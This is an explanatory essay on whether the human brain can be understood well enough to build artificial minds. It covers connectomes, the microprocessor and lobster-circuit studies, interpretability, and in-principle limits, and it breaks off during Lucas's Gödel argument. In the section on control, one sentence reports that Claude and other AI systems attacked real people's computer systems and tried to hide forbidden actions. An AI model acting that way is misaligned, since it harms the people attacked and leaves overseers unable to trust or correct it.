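# Whether the Human Brain Can Be Understood Well Enough to Build Artificial Minds from It, and How Long That Would Take

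## Brains, models of brains, and three ways to build a mind

The human brain is the only working example of a human mind. Some people expect artificial minds to come from reverse-engineering it. Scientists would work out what its parts do and why, and engineers would then build something that does the same job. Other researchers hope to copy a brain without explaining it first. Developers built the AI systems now in wide use without a theory of the brain.

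### Neurons, synapses and wiring

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends signals on. In humans and other vertebrates, it mostly does so with spikes, which are brief, all-or-nothing electrical pulses that travel along the cell's output fibre. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual baseline in the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as 0.5 to 4 spikes a second. Some sensory neurons in the fruit fly exceed 200 when stimulated. Most neurons in *C. elegans*, a millimetre-long worm often studied in laboratories, appear to signal with smoothly varying voltages instead of spikes.

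A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another. The gap between the two is 20 to 30 nanometres wide. A spike arriving on one side releases a chemical that makes the neuron on the other side either more or less likely to fire. Synapses strengthen, weaken, form and disappear with experience. Neuroscientists use the term plasticity for these changes and for changes in the neurons themselves. Plasticity is how a brain learns and remembers.

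Neuromodulators, such as dopamine and serotonin, are chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond, whereas an ordinary synapse affects one neighbouring neuron. Their effects can last for hours. Neuropeptides, a family of small signalling molecules, often act as neuromodulators. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 kinds of neuropeptide, at least as many as the worm has neurons.

A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. Making one destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the dead tissue, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice through an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, which is called proofreading. John White and colleagues published the first connectome, of the worm *C. elegans*, in 1986. *Neuronal wiring diagram of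 an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses in the brain of one adult female fruit fly. Electron microscope images show little about the molecules that set the strength of each synapse, and nothing about what the neurons were doing while the animal was alive.

### How big the job is

The animals that matter most in this field differ enormously in size. The figures below are from Zanichelli and colleagues, rounded.

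| Animal | Neurons | Brain volume (mm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | 0.002 (whole body) |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | 0.08 |
| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 | 0.04 |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 420–460 |
| Human | about 86 billion | 1.0–1.4 million |

The neuron count rises nearly 500-fold from worm to fly, 500-fold again from fly to mouse, and about 1,200-fold from mouse to human.

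The figure of 86 billion neurons for the human brain is less certain than its popularity suggests. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that it comes from four male brains, which show only that the average is between 73 and 99 billion. A second study used the same technique on the brains of five elderly women and gave a range of 61 to 73 billion. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the usual figure, even though Lent's own group produced the lower range. The dispute hardly matters here, because an error of a quarter is small compared with a factor of 1,200.

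The neuron counts in the table measure how much there is to map, record and compute, but they don't rank minds. Elephants have an estimated 257 billion neurons, three times as many as people. In humans, about 16 billion neurons are in the cortex and about 69 billion are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that takes up a tenth of the brain's volume and is best known for coordinating movement.

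### Models of brains

A brain model is a computer program in which equations stand for neurons and synapses. One of the simplest versions treats each neuron as a single point with a voltage. Inputs push the voltage up or down, and it leaks back towards its resting level. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. More detailed versions divide each neuron into compartments and track its ion channels, the pores through which electric charge enters and leaves. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) estimates that a detailed model of one neuron can easily have 50,000 adjustable numbers.

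Modellers set a brain model's parameters partly from measurements. A connectome determines which units connect, and recordings of living neurons help to determine how each one behaves. Where measurements are missing, modellers borrow values from other species or use software to search for values that make the model's activity look right. They sometimes find several incompatible sets of values that fit equally well, so a model can reproduce what a brain does without working the way the brain works. In this field, a model that matches only the outputs is called a simulation, and one that also reproduces the internal causes is called an emulation.

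### Three routes to an artificial mind

One route is whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain by scanning all of it and running the resulting model on a computer. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) is the roadmap that the field still uses as its starting point. This route requires an enormous number of facts about brain tissue and the local rules by which each kind of part affects its neighbours, but not a theory of how thinking arises from them. Zanichelli and colleagues list three things that would have to be measured. These are the brain's activity while the animal is alive, its wiring after death, and the molecules that distinguish one type of cell or synapse from another. Nobody yet knows which further details a copy could safely omit, though candidates include hormones, the non-neuronal cells called glia, and the drift of signalling molecules through the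 tissue. Copying a brain therefore still takes some understanding, because deciding what to leave out requires a judgement about what matters.

Another route is brain-like AI, which uses the brain's main learning and decision algorithms without copying any particular brain, so an engineer can do without most of the wiring. Steven Byrnes's series of posts *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* describes the brain as a combination of large-scale learning algorithms, for instance in the cortex, and specific reflexes that evolution built into older structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle the full range of mental work that people do.) If that picture is right, the builder has to find the learning rules and the built-in drives, but can ignore what any particular brain has learned, because the machine will do its own learning.

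*The whole brain architecture approach* (Yamakawa, 2021) proposes following the brain's anatomy more closely. Developers would draw a reference diagram of the brain's components and the information that flows between them, then write software for each component that fits the diagram. Yamakawa argues that this narrows the search, because the number of possible designs for a general intelligence is huge, and far fewer resemble the brain, which is a design that works. Yamakawa concedes that extracting the brain's operating principles from neuroscience data is the hard part.

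The remaining route is to build a working system without a theory of the brain. Today's large language models were built this way. Developers start with a network whose weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects the next, are random. They feed it text, compare its guess at the next word with the actual next word, and use a procedure called backpropagation to adjust every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. They repeat this a vast number of times. No step requires knowledge of neurons. The phrase "neural network" and the rough idea of many simple connected units came from neuroscience, but Schons considers that these networks have very little in common with brain tissue. This route needs a great deal of computing power and of text produced by human brains, but almost no knowledge of how those brains produced it.

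The boundaries between the routes are a matter of convenience. Jeff Clune drew them differently in *AI-GAs* (2019), which describes a "mimic path" for detailed recreations of animal brains, a "manual path" for AI that people design piece by piece (including any pieces they borrow from neuroscience), and a path on which algorithms generate the AI by learning in simulated worlds. Clune expected many hybrids.

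Before language models, experts had no clear favourite. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked experts which approaches might contribute most to AI that could do most human jobs. Respondents to the survey, now online as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), could pick several. Cognitive science got 47.9%, algorithms from computational neuroscience 42% and whole brain emulation 29%. Among the ingredients of today's models, artificial neural networks got 39.6%, faster hardware 37.3% and large datasets 35.5%. Emulation was the choice of 46% of respondents who attended conferences on AGI, but none of the most-cited AI researchers chose it.

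### Human-level and human-like

People often use "human-like AI" to mean one of two things. It can mean human-level AI, which can do what people can do, or strictly human-like AI, which also does it in a human way, with similar learning, motives or inner workings.

A machine can be human-like without being capable, or the reverse. A perfect emulation of a newborn's brain would be as human-like as a machine could be but would have almost no skills. Schons observes that language models already surpass people at many cognitive tasks and yet "don't work like our brains". Byrnes, in *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, disputes how capable these models are, arguing that they are not AGI because they have large gaps in carrying out long plans on their own. Someone could take either side of this disagreement about ability and still agree that the models are not built like people.

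Fluent imitation makes the two especially easy to confuse. Zanichelli and colleagues imagine a language model trained on one person's diary. It would write in the diarist's style and express the diarist's opinions. If asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions, it would probably make up something plausible. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there wasn't one. The diary contains far too little information to specify the diarist's brain, so the model's ability to write like the diarist is weak evidence that it works like that brain.

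### Four claims

The expectation that artificial minds will come from studying the brain contains four claims:

1. The human brain can be understood.
2. Understanding it may take decades.
3. Once people understand it, a human-like system would be technically straightforward to build.
4. The brain is only one of many possible designs for a mind.

They sound like steps in a single argument, but a person can consistently accept some and reject others.

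Someone might be sure that neuroscience will succeed and still reject "decades" as the timescale, because they expect AI to do most of the research within a few years or expect the work to take centuries. But if nobody can ever understand the brain, no estimate of how long it will take can be right. Evidence about pace also has to concern the right task. Based on past trends, Schons estimates that high-speed recording of a whole mouse brain is decades away, which supports a long wait for understanding only if understanding depends on such recordings.

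The claim about building is conditional, so it could be true even if we never fully understand the brain. It could also be false, because full understanding might not be enough to build a mind. Similarly, physicists worked out in the 1930s how the Sun releases its energy, but by the end of the century engineers still hadn't built a power station that worked on the same principle.

A builder might also need far less than full understanding. Byrnes argues in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety series just finished* that understanding the brain well enough to make brain-like AGI is "dramatically easier" than understanding the brain. He compares the easier task to knowing how to train an image-recognition network, which many people can do without being able to explain what the trained network's individual weights do. If the comparison holds, brain-like AI could arrive while most of the brain is still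 not understood, and its timing would depend little on whether full understanding is possible.

The claim that the brain is one design among many does not depend on progress in neuroscience. If it is true, human-level AI need not wait for anyone to understand the brain, though a human-like system still might. But a possible design can still be very hard to find. Yamakawa assumes that the space of designs is large, and argues for staying near the brain because such a large space is hard to search. If the claim is false and only something close to a brain can be a mind, developers who ignore neuroscience would eventually get stuck. When artificial minds arrive would then depend on the first three claims, unless somebody copied a brain without understanding it.

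## What it would mean to understand a brain

Whether people can understand the human brain depends on what counts as understanding. It can mean at least four abilities: predicting what a brain will do, controlling or repairing it, explaining it in terms a person can follow, and building something that does the same job. Someone who understands a simple machine usually has all four, as a good bicycle mechanic does, but people often have one without the others when a system is complicated.

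### Predicting, controlling, explaining and building

Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses from repeating cycles in their records, without a correct explanation of what causes an eclipse or any ability to prevent or produce one. Similarly, convolutional neural networks, a type of image-recognition program, can predict the activity of neurons in the visual cortex of primates. Grace Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, reports the complaint that such models "replace one black box with another", because training sets their weights and how they work remains mysterious. Hand-designed models are easier to explain but often match the data badly. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) lists several such failures, including the Gabor filter, a mathematical detector for stripes of a particular width and angle that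 was long the standard description of neurons in the first visual area of the cortex.

Seismologists, by contrast, can explain an earthquake as the slip of a fault after moving plates have built up strain along it, but they can't predict the date of the next large one or prevent it. Lindsay's example from the brain is the chain of visual areas that recognises objects, which neuroscientists describe as "untangling" its input. Pictures of a dog and pictures of a chair produce overlapping patterns of activity in the early areas and well-separated patterns in the later ones. This account helps people think of new experiments, but it isn't a quantitative model, and nobody could build an object recogniser from it alone.

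People can also control a system before they understand it. Doctors have used general anaesthetics to make patients temporarily unconscious since the 1840s, and researchers still disagree about how the drugs do this. Kamoun (2017), in *Can a biologist fix a smartphone?*, similarly argues that biologists can alter an organism by rewriting its genome "without any particularly deep understanding" of the rest of the organism, because the two are separate in roughly the way that software is separate from hardware.

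Large language models are the obvious example of something people have built without being able to explain it. Anthropic, which develops some of the most capable models, writes on the front page of its *Transformer Circuits Thread* that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Developers don't fully control them either. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) says that Anthropic's model Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

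### Marr's three levels

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr, with Tomaso Poggio, distinguished three levels at which someone can study a system that processes information. The computational level is the problem the system solves, such as adding two numbers. The algorithmic level is the series of steps that leads to the answer, which for addition could be to add the right-hand column, carry the one and move left. The implementation level is the physical stuff that carries out the steps, which might be pencil marks, beads on an abacus or transistors. One algorithm can run on many kinds of hardware, and several algorithms can solve the same problem.

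The four abilities require understanding at different levels. Prediction doesn't depend on any particular level. A statistical fit to past behaviour may be enough, or a simulation of every physical part, even if the person running it doesn't know what the parts are for. Repair usually requires knowing the implementation, at least of the broken part, and knowing enough about the problem to tell whether the repair has worked.

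Explaining a brain requires knowing the algorithm it uses. Lindsay thinks most neuroscientists who study circuits are looking for roughly this, although they rarely say so explicitly. They want a simplified series of steps that leaves out most of the detail in the recordings but still lets them reason about the system.

How much of the brain a builder must understand depends on the method. Copying a brain requires knowing how it is physically implemented. Doing the brain's job in different materials requires knowing the problem it solves and the algorithm it uses. Training a network requires only knowing the problem and having a learning procedure that will find an algorithm, which may not be the brain's.

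Explanation is also the hardest of the four to check. We can compare a prediction with what happens and test a machine by running it, but an explanation can feel right and be wrong. Lindsay quotes the philosopher Carl Craver's warning that the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding. Lindsay's remedy is to derive a new experiment from the explanation and see whether the result is as expected.

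### The radio and the microprocessor

The biologist Yuri Lazebnik used repair as the test of understanding in his 2002 essay *Can a biologist fix a radio?* Lazebnik imagines biologists who know no electronics and study radios as they would cells. They buy many identical radios, open them and sort the parts into families by shape and colour. They change the colours to see whether the music sounds worse. They remove parts one by one, or shoot the radios with metal particles at close range, and note which fault follows each kind of damage.

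At the end, the biologists have a long catalogue of parts and know which ones a radio needs to work. They could probably replace a part that had visibly burnt out. But a radio can also fail because a tunable part is at the wrong setting, even though no part is broken or missing. An engineer can fix this with a circuit diagram and a quantitative language for what each part does to a signal. Lazebnik wanted biologists to develop such a language for cells.

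The radio was a thought experiment, but in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) ran an actual experiment on a more complicated machine, the MOS 6502. This processor was used in the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. A team called Visual6502 had already removed the casing from several of these chips with hot acid, photographed the silicon and traced the connections among its 3,510 switching transistors, which in effect gave them the chip's connectome. A simulator built from it tracks every transistor and is accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated the start-up of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours of an animal.

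Jonas and Kording also knew what a good answer would look like, since most computer science students learn it. The processor fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, sends numbers from small stores called registers to an arithmetic unit, and saves the result. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. They wanted to see whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead towards this description.

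| Method | What it found | What it missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several "types", one of which controls three registers | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Disabling one transistor at a time | 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games, 186 stopped just one | The transistors that stopped one game do simple jobs, such as addition, and aren't specific to it |
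| Comparing each transistor's switching with the brightness of the screen | A few transistors with strong "preferences" for certain brightnesses | The examples chosen have no direct role in setting brightness |
| Averaging activity over small regions | Rhythms that look much like brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | Registers affect the accumulator, where results collect (correct) | In Pitfall, the accumulator's effect on the registers |
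| Reducing all the activity to six underlying patterns | The chip's clock, and its switching between reading and writing memory | How the chip processes what it reads |

The second row is the best-known result. A researcher who didn't know better might announce the discovery of the Donkey Kong transistors.

Jonas and Kording already had three of the four abilities before they ran any of these analyses. With the wiring diagram and the known behaviour of a transistor, they could predict every voltage on the chip, switch any transistor on or off, and run a working copy. Their analyses were supposed to add the fourth ability, explanation, but didn't. The result is somewhat encouraging for people who hope to copy a brain without explaining it, but nobody can yet describe what a neuron does to its inputs as exactly as engineers can describe a transistor.

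### Is the chip a fair test?

When a draft of the paper appeared in 2016, some neuroscientists thought it attacked a straw man. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading" in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. A small team designed the 6502 in a few years, whereas millions of years of evolution shaped the brain for particular tasks. Brains are also highly redundant, so one circuit can often stand in for another. A chip's software is separate from its hardware, but a brain stores what it learns by changing its wiring.

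I find the point about software the most damaging, in the sense that it explains the odd result about Donkey Kong.

The game's rules are in the program that the chip reads, not in its transistors, so disabling transistors could not have located them. *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor? Is that a relevant question?* (SelfAwarePatterns blog, 2017) adds that damage to a particular brain region very often removes a particular ability. Neurologists wouldn't see that pattern if brains were general-purpose machines like the 6502.

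Jonas and Kording anticipated much of this, and reply that most of the differences should make the chip easier to study than the brain. It has one kind of transistor rather than hundreds of kinds of neuron, it has no randomness, and experimenters can reach every part of it. Redundancy in the brain makes damage harder to interpret, because healthy tissue may take over the job. They also argue that finding where an ability resides does not amount to understanding it, because knowing the location does not establish what the tissue there does.

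Experiments on real brains support them on this. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe work on zebra finches in which a bird's song breaks down at once when experimenters briefly silence a certain brain region, but recovers after they permanently destroy that region. The sudden silencing had disrupted other circuits downstream, so the first result alone would have been misleading about what the region does.

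But neuroscientists have sometimes done better than the analyses in the table. Hu and colleagues also describe a 2016 experiment on mice that were waiting to make a movement. Neural activity on both sides of the brain predicts the coming movement. When the experimenters silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the right pattern, but when they silenced both, it didn't recover before the wait was over. So either side can hold the plan, and each can restore it in the other. The experimenters got this modest explanation by choosing interventions that would distinguish between rival hypotheses.

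Jonas and Kording concede that they would have learned more if they had controlled which instructions the chip was running, or had known to look for adders. Their result is therefore good evidence against collecting data and running standard analyses in the hope that an explanation will emerge, but weak evidence that nobody can explain a brain.

### Thirty neurons in a lobster

The stomatogastric ganglion is a cluster of about thirty neurons that drives the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Neuroscientists have studied it for decades and have its wiring diagram, so it is a good test of how much such a diagram helps in understanding a living nervous system.

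One of its outputs is the pyloric rhythm, a cycle of three bursts that repeats about every one and a half seconds. A small group of pacemaker neurons fires first and inhibits the others. As the inhibition wears off, a neuron called LP rebounds and fires, and then a group called PY does the same. A person can follow this explanation, and it covers the problem, the steps and the parts.

It doesn't fix the numbers. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) built a simplified model with one unit for the pacemakers, one for LP and one for PY. They gave each of its seven synapses five or six possible strengths, from zero to overwhelming, and used five or six versions of each neuron. They then simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

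About a fifth of these, 4,047,375, produced the three bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then applied a stricter test, which required each of 15 measurements of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst, to fall within the range they had recorded from 99 lobsters. Still, 452,516 circuits passed, or 2.2% of the total. The successful circuits included every possible combination of the model neurons, and all but one of the synapses could take any strength in the tested range. In one pair of circuits with nearly the same rhythm, every setting shown differed at least threefold.

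Different settings of a circuit's parts can produce the same overall behaviour, which neuroscientists call degeneracy. The simulations also showed that circuits with identical wiring and synapse strengths produced very different rhythms when the neurons themselves differed. A connectome alone would therefore not have been enough to predict the output, even if it included the strength of every synapse.

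These circuits were models, and *Models wagging the dog*, by Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues, questioned whether real circuits have such varied settings. Prinz and colleagues cite some direct evidence that they do: in measurements of the same identified neuron in different animals, the conductance density of a given ion channel varied severalfold. They also accept that fewer circuits might work if each had to keep working under neuromodulators, as a real ganglion does.

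Degeneracy affects the four abilities differently. The explanation in terms of inhibition and rebound still works, because it applies to circuits with very different settings. Prediction and control get harder, because two lobsters with the same rhythm could respond differently to a drug or a change in temperature, and a researcher who had recorded only the rhythm couldn't tell them apart.

Degeneracy mostly helps a builder, because hundreds of thousands of combinations of settings produce the right rhythm and any of them will do. But nearly 98% of the combinations failed the strict test, and Prinz and colleagues stress that success depends on how the settings fit together. A modeller who measures each setting in a different animal and combines the averages may end up with a circuit that doesn't work.

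### Artificial neural networks

Lindsay argues that artificial neural networks are a better test of neuroscience's methods than a microprocessor because, unlike a microprocessor, they learn. Training stores a network's skills in its connections, much as learning does in a brain. Experimenters can read every weight, record every unit and repeat the whole of training with one thing changed. If they still can't explain the network, the reason can't be that they failed to record part of it.

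Some of neuroscience's usual ways of interpreting neurons have already done badly on this test. For decades researchers assumed that a neuron that responds strongly to one kind of thing must be important for processing it. Lindsay reports that in artificial networks such selectivity matters much less than the neuroscience literature suggests, and that more of it sometimes goes with worse performance.

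*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) draws the same contrast as Byrnes between knowing how to train a network and knowing how the trained network works. A programmer can define an image-recognition network in fewer than 100 lines of code, but the trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can say how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to those weights.

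Lillicrap and Kording think the reason is that people can only grasp a short description, and some skills don't have one. Three rules are enough to play noughts and crosses without losing, although there are 255,168 possible games. Nobody has found a comparable set of rules for Go. Recognising everyday objects requires many separate facts, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children often hold them. Lillicrap and Kording expect that brains have no short description either, and they advise neuroscientists to study how the brain learns before asking how it works.

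But an explanation doesn't have to include all the information a system contains. A librarian can explain how a library is organised without reciting the books. Lillicrap and Kording allow that such simplified descriptions may be useful, but they argue that a short description could never perform a task in a complicated domain, because it would lack the necessary facts. If so, a person could have a good explanation of a brain and still be unable to build one from that explanation alone, because the machine would have to learn the facts for itself.

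Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain trained networks by their internal parts. They have had successes, such as tracing the group of components that a language model uses to identify the indirect object of a clause. But *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that explanations typically cover only "a narrow subset of capabilities, prompts, or neurons". Hu and colleagues describe problems that neuroscientists have also met. A researcher can find information inside a network that the network never uses. When someone disables one component, later components may partly compensate, so the effect of the damage is a poor guide to what the component did.

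Two of the leading teams have also moved away from the goal of complete explanation. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind announced a turn from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems where they could measure progress directly. Lindsey reports a similar shift at Anthropic a year later, motivated more by urgency than by despair, since the company needs tools to investigate and catch bad behaviour in current models.

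Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, is much more hopeful in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI explained only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. With better tools and a newer model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata now estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function (counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately) and that only 2–4% remain unexplained. The audits behind these estimates are preliminary, and the figures depend on what counts as one function.

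If the estimate holds up, it removes one of the main reasons for thinking that trained networks are too tangled to explain. Knowing what each neuron does would help a great deal, but it still wouldn't explain how the neurons together produce a particular result, just as knowing each employee's job doesn't explain how a large company reached a particular decision.

### What a builder needs

Someone who wants to build an artificial mind needs a working equivalent, and needs the other three abilities only to the extent that they help build it. Even for brain-like AI, what the builder needs to know is closer to Lillicrap and Kording's 100 lines of code than to the millions of weights.

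Explanation can still save a builder a great deal of work. A builder who knows that a circuit relies on inhibition and rebound can tell which details to keep and which to drop, and where to start looking when the copy fails. Explanation also helps after the machine is running, when its owners want to know why it did something and how to prevent it from happening again.

Under a test that Jonas and Kording mention, a person understands a brain region when an entirely synthetic part could replace it. The test suits builders well, and engineers have begun to try such replacements for some sensory and memory systems. Passing it requires an accurate account of the region's inputs, its outputs and how it turns one into the other, but nobody has to find that account satisfying. For most of the brain, the synthetic part would also have to keep learning, so a record of how the region responds today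 would not be enough.

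## Whether complete understanding is possible at all

The obstacles described so far are practical, and better tools and more data might overcome them. Some philosophers and scientists think there is also an obstacle in principle, and that people will never fully understand the brain however good their methods become. They give very different reasons, and most of these reasons would not stop someone from building a mind.

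### Can a brain hold a description of itself?

One argument against complete understanding is that a person would need to hold a complete description of the brain in their head. A brain can't store a complete description of a brain, let alone store it alongside everything else its owner knows, so no brain can completely understand itself. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a version of this argument in *The Sensory Order* (1952), reasoning that anything that explains must be more complex than what it explains.

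This is false as a rule about all systems. Programmers write short programs called quines that print their own complete source code. A quine contains a piece of text that describes the rest of the program, and it prints that text twice, once as code and once in quotation marks.

Nobody knows of a similar trick for a brain's own synapses, so the rule may well hold for one person's memory. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses. Just listing which neuron each one leads to would take 37 bits per synapse, or about 460 terabytes for the whole brain. Nobody could memorise that much, but it would fit on twenty large hard drives.

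Scientists don't have to memorise a full description of the brain. They divide a subject among thousands of people and write down what they find, just as no single engineer knows every part of an airliner. They also look for general principles, which are much shorter than full descriptions. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of data, which is enough to grow a brain, given a living cell to start from, and then a body and a childhood. Hayek thought that people could explain the principle on which the brain works, but not every detail of it.

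### Concepts that people may not be able to form

Colin McGinn, a philosopher, is concerned with the kinds of ideas that people can have. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), McGinn calls a mind "cognitively closed" to some feature of the world if it can't form the concepts needed to grasp that feature. Monkeys are closed to electrons in this sense. McGinn argues that people are closed to the link between the brain and consciousness:

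1. Some natural property of the brain explains why its activity comes with experience, such as the feeling of pain.
2. People could discover this property only by introspection, or by observing brains and reasoning from what they observe.
3. Introspection reveals experiences, but not how they depend on the brain.
4. Observation reveals only things in space, such as cells and currents, and reasoning from those leads only to more things of the same general kind.
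5. So people can't discover the property.

McGinn doesn't think the link is supernatural. A mind with different concepts might find it easy to understand.

Daniel Dennett replied in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) that monkeys are a bad precedent. A monkey can't understand even the question about electrons, whereas people understand the question about consciousness well enough to argue over it. This doesn't prove that people can find the answer, but it leaves McGinn without a clear example of a creature that can understand a question but never its answer. The step from observation to "more things of the same general kind" is also doubtful. Physicists started from what they could observe and arrived at curved spacetime and quantum fields, which are nothing like what they observed.

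McGinn's conclusion applies to experience, not ability. David Chalmers, the philosopher who named the "hard problem" of explaining experience, expects science to explain how people focus their attention or recall a memory, according to Gizmodo's *You Might Never Upload Your Brain Into a Computer*. A builder has to reproduce those abilities. If McGinn is right, the builder could succeed completely and still have no theory that would settle whether the machine felt anything.

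### A circuit that nobody designed

Steven Byrnes argues more modestly in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* that the brain probably does some useful things in ways that are impossible to understand in practice, with no explanation much shorter than a simulation. Evolution keeps whatever works, even if it is messy, and it can use any of the many physical side effects that neurons have besides their main signals. For example, a dendrite, one of a neuron's input branches, also acts as a spring if something tugs on it.

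Byrnes's best example is a circuit that Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved in 1996. Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic gates an experimenter can rewire by loading a string of bits. The circuit had to distinguish a tone of 1,000 cycles a second from one of 10,000 by holding its output at a high voltage for one and a low voltage for the other. Thompson limited it to a ten-by-ten-cell corner of the chip and gave it no clock. This made the task look almost impossible, because each gate reacts within nanoseconds and a cycle of either tone lasts many thousands of times longer.

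Thompson began with 50 random strings of bits, loaded each one into the real chip, played the tones and scored the output. He made the next 50 from the best strings, with some mixing and random changes. After two or three weeks and about 5,000 generations, the chip distinguished the tones almost perfectly.

Only 37 gates mattered. A few of those had no wired path to the output, so a perfect wiring diagram would have shown them as irrelevant. But the circuit worked worse when Thompson held them at a fixed value, apparently because they affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. Byrnes adds that the circuit ran differently on chips that were supposed to be identical, and that it didn't use all its transistors as on/off switches.

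The circuit is hard to explain, but that doesn't make it impossible. In 1999, Thompson and Paul Layzell worked out a good part of its behaviour with ordinary laboratory methods, though they couldn't fully account for its timing. The circuit's mechanism is strange, but it does a simple job, telling two tones apart, which an engineer could do by counting their cycles against a clock. Byrnes expects that most of what makes people intelligent is also simple in function, even if the brain does it in a strange way.

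### Two mysteries that people have since solved

Byrnes also mentioned two patterns in mathematics that nobody could explain at the time, the fifth Busy Beaver number and the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians have since determined the fifth Busy Beaver number, but the Riemann hypothesis remains unproven.

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a small table of rules. The fifth Busy Beaver number is the largest number of steps that a two-symbol machine with five internal states can take before it stops, if it starts from a blank tape. To find it, someone has to work out which of the five-state machines never stop. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. A year later Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove this was the maximum.

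An online collaboration, most of whose members had no academic post, proved the fifth Busy Beaver value in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof. They reduced about 16.7 trillion possible machines to 181,385,789 to check, and wrote general methods that dealt with all but 13, each of which needed its own proof. One of the 13 falls into a repeating loop only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps. Nobody had managed to classify another, Skelet #17, until Xu (2024) proved in *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number* that it never stops. It runs a disguised version of Gray code, a way of counting in which only one digit changes at a time.

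The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, and it governs how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Calculations had always agreed with it, but nobody knew why. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day.

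People then had a correct proof that they couldn't follow. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a version in ordinary mathematical prose would run to about 60,000 pages. But on 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a version over 200 times shorter, at about 76,000 lines. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein) is a 265-page draft guide in the style of classical number theory, but it rests on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but leaves out one necessary bound.

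These results make it much harder to argue that an explanation doesn't exist just because nobody has found it. The Riemann hypothesis had gone unsolved for 167 years, though Byrnes's post did assume that it probably had an explanation.

However, they don't make explanations easy to grasp. Nobody can give one neat reason why 47,176,870 is the record. Instead, people have a catalogue in which a few methods cover nearly every case and the rest each need separate treatment. A finished account of the brain could easily look like that, since blind search also produced the brain.

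Some machines also remain unexplained. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists the sixth Busy Beaver number as unsolved, and Blanchard and colleagues, echoing Brady, predict that nobody will ever prove its value. One obstacle is a six-state machine called Antihydra. It in effect starts with the number 8 and repeatedly multiplies by one and a half, rounding down, and it stops only if the odd results ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. Nobody can prove that it runs forever, although the chance that it ever stops is below one in 10 to the power of 224 million if odd and even results come up like coin tosses.

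That kind of ignorance hardly matters for a brain. The unsolved question is what Antihydra does given infinite time, and a brain runs for about a century at most. People already know exactly how Antihydra works at each step, and an engineer could safely rely on it not to stop.

### Is the brain computable?

The remaining arguments are more threatening to a builder, because their conclusion is that no computer could do what a brain does. The philosopher John Lucas published the best-known version in 1961:

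1. A computer that proves theorems follows a fixed set of formal rules.
2. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of such rules that covers basic arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable.
3. A human mathematician can see that this statement is true.
4. So the human mind is not a computer.

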